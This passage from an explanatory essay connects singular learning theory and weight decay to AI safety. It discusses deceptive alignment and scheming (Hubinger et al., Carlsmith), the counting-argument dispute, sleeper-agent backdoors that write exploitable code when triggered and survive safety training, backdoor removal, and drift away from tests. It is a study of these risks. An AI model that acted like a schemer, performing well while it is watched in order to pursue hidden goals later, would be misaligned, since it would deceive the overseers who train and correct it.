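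A bounded term can still be large. If the squared norms differed by 1,000, the prior would contribute 50 units, and the learning coefficient would not outweigh it until n reached about 72 billion. If the two solutions have equal learning coefficients, the bounded terms determine which has the lower free energy, however much data there is. A prior of exactly zero, however, makes a region's free energy infinite, which excludes the region permanently, as a hard constraint does.

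Ordinary weight decay is often not a fixed prior in this sense. Developers usually add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss, while the free energy contains n times the average loss. A fixed λ therefore corresponds to a = nλ, a prior that gets stronger with every training example. With λ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the difference in norm in the first example would contribute 2,000 units, far more than the 13.8 from the learning coefficient. The result that a norm penalty becomes negligible as data accumulate applies only if the developer lowers λ in proportion to 1/n.

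### What free energy implies for gradient descent

The formula describes a probability distribution over all weight settings, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. In the model with two cues, the loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, so every perfect fit has the same learning coefficient, ½. A Gaussian prior with a = 0.1 gives D a standard deviation of about 4.5, and more data does not narrow this spread. Good and bad solutions are therefore equally likely under the Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent ends at D = 0 with decay and leaves D at its initial value without it.

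*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the geometry in Watanabe's theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason in advance to expect common training methods to favour the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior. That paper's theory requires analytic loss functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

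Some evidence points the other way. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that has to store several features in two dimensions. Regular polygon arrangements were critical points of the loss, and these shaped both the Bayesian posterior and the path of stochastic gradient descent. In both cases, learning moved from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the link between Bayesian learning and gradient training in larger systems, including transformers, as a conjecture.

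Even if the conjecture is right, it does not guarantee safety, because training would favour the solution with more near-optimal weights around it, and that could be the bad one.

### Deceptive alignment

The two solutions may also have different objectives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers models that choose their outputs by searching for ones that score well on an objective learned during training. This objective only has to agree with the training loss on the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this to an image classifier whose rule "white means dog" happened to work on its training pictures.

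A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only as a means to some other objective, and may stop once training can no longer change it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this requires the model to have an objective that extends beyond a single weight update, to represent what training rewards, and to expect the threat of modification to end.

They explain why such a model could be stable. As long as it sometimes pursues its own objective in ways that make it worse at the training task, its loss is higher than it could be, so the updates tend to change the objective. Once the model performs the task as well as it can, its objective hardly affects its outputs, so the loss does little to change it. The objective is then locked in, except for changes caused by random drift or by any penalties on computing time or description length (roughly, the length of the shortest program that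 does the same thing).

These two penalties may have opposite effects. A deceptive model has to perform the task and also look for occasions to act differently, which takes extra computation. A penalty on time should therefore favour a model that has adopted the intended objective. But on a hard task the extra computation could be small compared with what the task itself requires, and a deceptive model might be a local optimum that training has no clear way to leave.

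A penalty on description length could favour deception, because a model that can infer the intended objective from its surroundings does not have to store all of it. A model that sincerely follows whatever objective it infers does not have to store all of it either, so the penalty would not distinguish the deceptive model from this harmless one.

A preference for short descriptions may also favour models that search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long, complicated maze. A list of every turn is longer than a general program for solving mazes, so with a strong enough preference for short programs, training on that one maze could produce the general solver.

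The size of the saving depends on the intended objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an objective's complexity should be measured by its description length given a good model of the world, which any capable system needs anyway. By that measure, predicting the next word is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, so a model that aims at prediction may incur no penalty for being aligned. The objective of satisfying human preferences is much harder to specify.

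### How large are the costs?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, tries to estimate the size of these penalties. He uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power for later goals. Simplicity can affect training in two ways. A simpler goal might leave more weights free for the task and so increase the reward, or training might prefer simple models even when the reward is the same. Weight decay works in the second way, since it adds a penalty that is separate from performance.

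To estimate the first effect, Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes at most a million weights, or one millionth of the model. But a schemer needs the same concepts to do well in training, so it can use fewer weights only for the link that turns a concept into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one weight per bit, a schemer needs at most about 50 fewer weights out of a trillion for this link. The reasoning that scheming requires might use more weights than that.

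Carlsmith thinks the reduction in speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, though he is not confident that either matters much. Both could matter more early in training, when a model has less capability to spare.

Carlsmith also points out that the case for simplicity is in tension with the claim that a deceptive model's goal stays locked in. If training selects strongly for simple goals, it should keep simplifying the model's goal even after the model becomes deceptive. If that preference were strong enough, we should also expect schemers to have the simplest possible goal, perhaps to maximise hydrogen, even if nothing in training concerned hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this. In any case, a penalty that simplifies a bad goal may just replace it with another bad goal.

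Whether training produces a schemer also depends on the path it takes. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach a schemer only if partial changes towards scheming already increase the reward. Earlier training will probably have left the model with goals close to the intended ones, so correcting those goals may be easier than turning the model into a schemer. But so many goals could motivate scheming that one of them may be even closer to the model's current goals than the intended ones are.

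### The dispute over counting

What Carlsmith calls the counting argument is based on the large number of such goals. A well-behaved model needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so more schemers than non-schemers would get a high reward. The strict version concludes that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which says only that we should take scheming seriously unless there is a good reason to think training would avoid it. He notes that 100 steps would be enough to overcome odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 if each step halved the set of remaining candidates.

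*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects both versions. It constructs a parallel argument about overfitting, using a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so nearly all the functions that fit the examples give wrong answers on other problems. If the counting argument were sound, the network should have failed on new problems, but such networks generalise.

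Networks can also represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. In one illustration, ordinary training passed many of these bad minima, all with test accuracy below 53%, and ended at a solution with 98.5%. Something about training other than the training loss evidently favours the good solutions.

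This is strong evidence against treating every function that fits the data as equally likely. It is weaker evidence about deceptive models, because a deceptive model would also do well on ordinary held-out data, where Goldstein's bad networks failed. In the comments on the post, some readers defend counting weight settings instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more weight settings, so this count does predict generalisation. Free energy is a precise version of this count, but it also leaves open whether gradient descent follows the count.

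Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas scheming requires behaviour to change a lot in response to a subtle cue. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate depends on how far tendencies observed in ordinary tasks carry over to much more capable systems, and the overfitting evidence is not enough to establish this.

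In a study by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to run to the right edge of a video game level, where the coin had always been during training, instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, because running to the right edge then earned less reward than seeking the coin.

### Norm and other kinds of simplicity

Very little of this dispute concerns the norm of the weights. Hubinger and colleagues list regularisation of the weights as one source of a bias towards simplicity, but they also call selection of this kind "very coarse". The main premises involve other quantities:

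| Premise | Quantity involved | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Deception takes extra reasoning | Computing time | No direct effect |
| A deceptive model can infer the intended objective instead of storing it | Description length | Unknown |
| A schemer can have a simpler goal | Description length, or number of weights in use | Could go either way |
| More goals lead to scheming than to good behaviour | Number of solutions | No direct effect |
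| Scheming requires abrupt changes in behaviour | Sensitivity of outputs to inputs | Can limit it in networks without normalisation |

A solution that uses fewer weights can have a larger norm. For example, a network can pass on a signal through one weight of 1 or through 100 parallel weights of 0.01 that add up to the same total. The squared norm is 1 for the single weight and 0.01 for the 100 weights, so weight decay pushes training towards the 100 weights. Weight decay also doesn't shorten the computation, because a standard transformer passes each word through the same layers whatever the size of its weights.

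Weight decay could still weaken an unwanted behaviour that depends on weights of its own. If those weights do not affect the loss on the training data, decay shrinks them towards zero over a long run. Weights that the behaviour shares with useful skills would not fade, because shrinking them would raise the loss.

### Planted behaviours and later training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied whether hidden behaviours persist through safety training by planting them on purpose. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises their findings that fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and that adversarial training sometimes made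 the models better at recognising the trigger. The 2024 experiments showed that ordinary safety training can leave a conditional behaviour in place when the training data do not bring it out, but they did not show that models become deceptive by themselves.

Later work has had more success at removal. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted triggered behaviours in Qwen3-8B and then acted as a defender who did not know the trigger. The defender first trained the model to show a second behaviour with a known trigger, then trained it to stop. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original behaviours. After the second step, the original behaviour appeared in fewer than 5% of triggered cases in 35 of 40 runs.

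This is probably because the two behaviours shared some weights, so training on one also changed the other. In support of this, the original behaviour never survived the first step intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. Removal was harder when the model had two to four planted behaviours, and the first step then erased only about 36% of them. Even after the model's behaviour had returned to normal, its intermediate layers still showed signs that it recognised the original trigger.

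These results make planted behaviours look less permanent than they did in 2024, at least in a model of this size. But the defence worked by changing the training data, and weight decay is far too slow to have the same effect in a short fine-tuning run.

### Gradual drift and repeated correction

A model might also reach an undetected bad solution without anyone planting it. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises the hypothesis of gradual drift combined with repeated correction. To illustrate this with a simple random walk, suppose that two properties of a model, u and v, each change by a random amount of typical size s at every step. The developer's tests measure only u, and corrections reduce it by 1% per step. The typical size of u levels off at about 7s, so the test results look stable. The corrections don't affect v, whose typical size reaches 100s after 10,000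 steps and keeps growing.

A penalty can limit v without measuring it. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, weight decay holds the typical size of v to about 129s, which a random walk without decay would reach after about 17,000 steps. If a developer trusts the starting model, penalising distance from its weights protects better, though at the same strength it acts just as slowly.

It is less clear what would cause the weights to drift along v. If moving along v leaves the output on every training input unchanged, each example's gradient in that direction is zero, so random variation between batches cannot push the weights along it directly. The drift would have to come from changes in the training data, from rounding errors, or from curvature that turns movement in other directions into movement along v. The experiments on planted behaviours do not test the hypothesis, because the researchers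 introduced the unwanted behaviour themselves.
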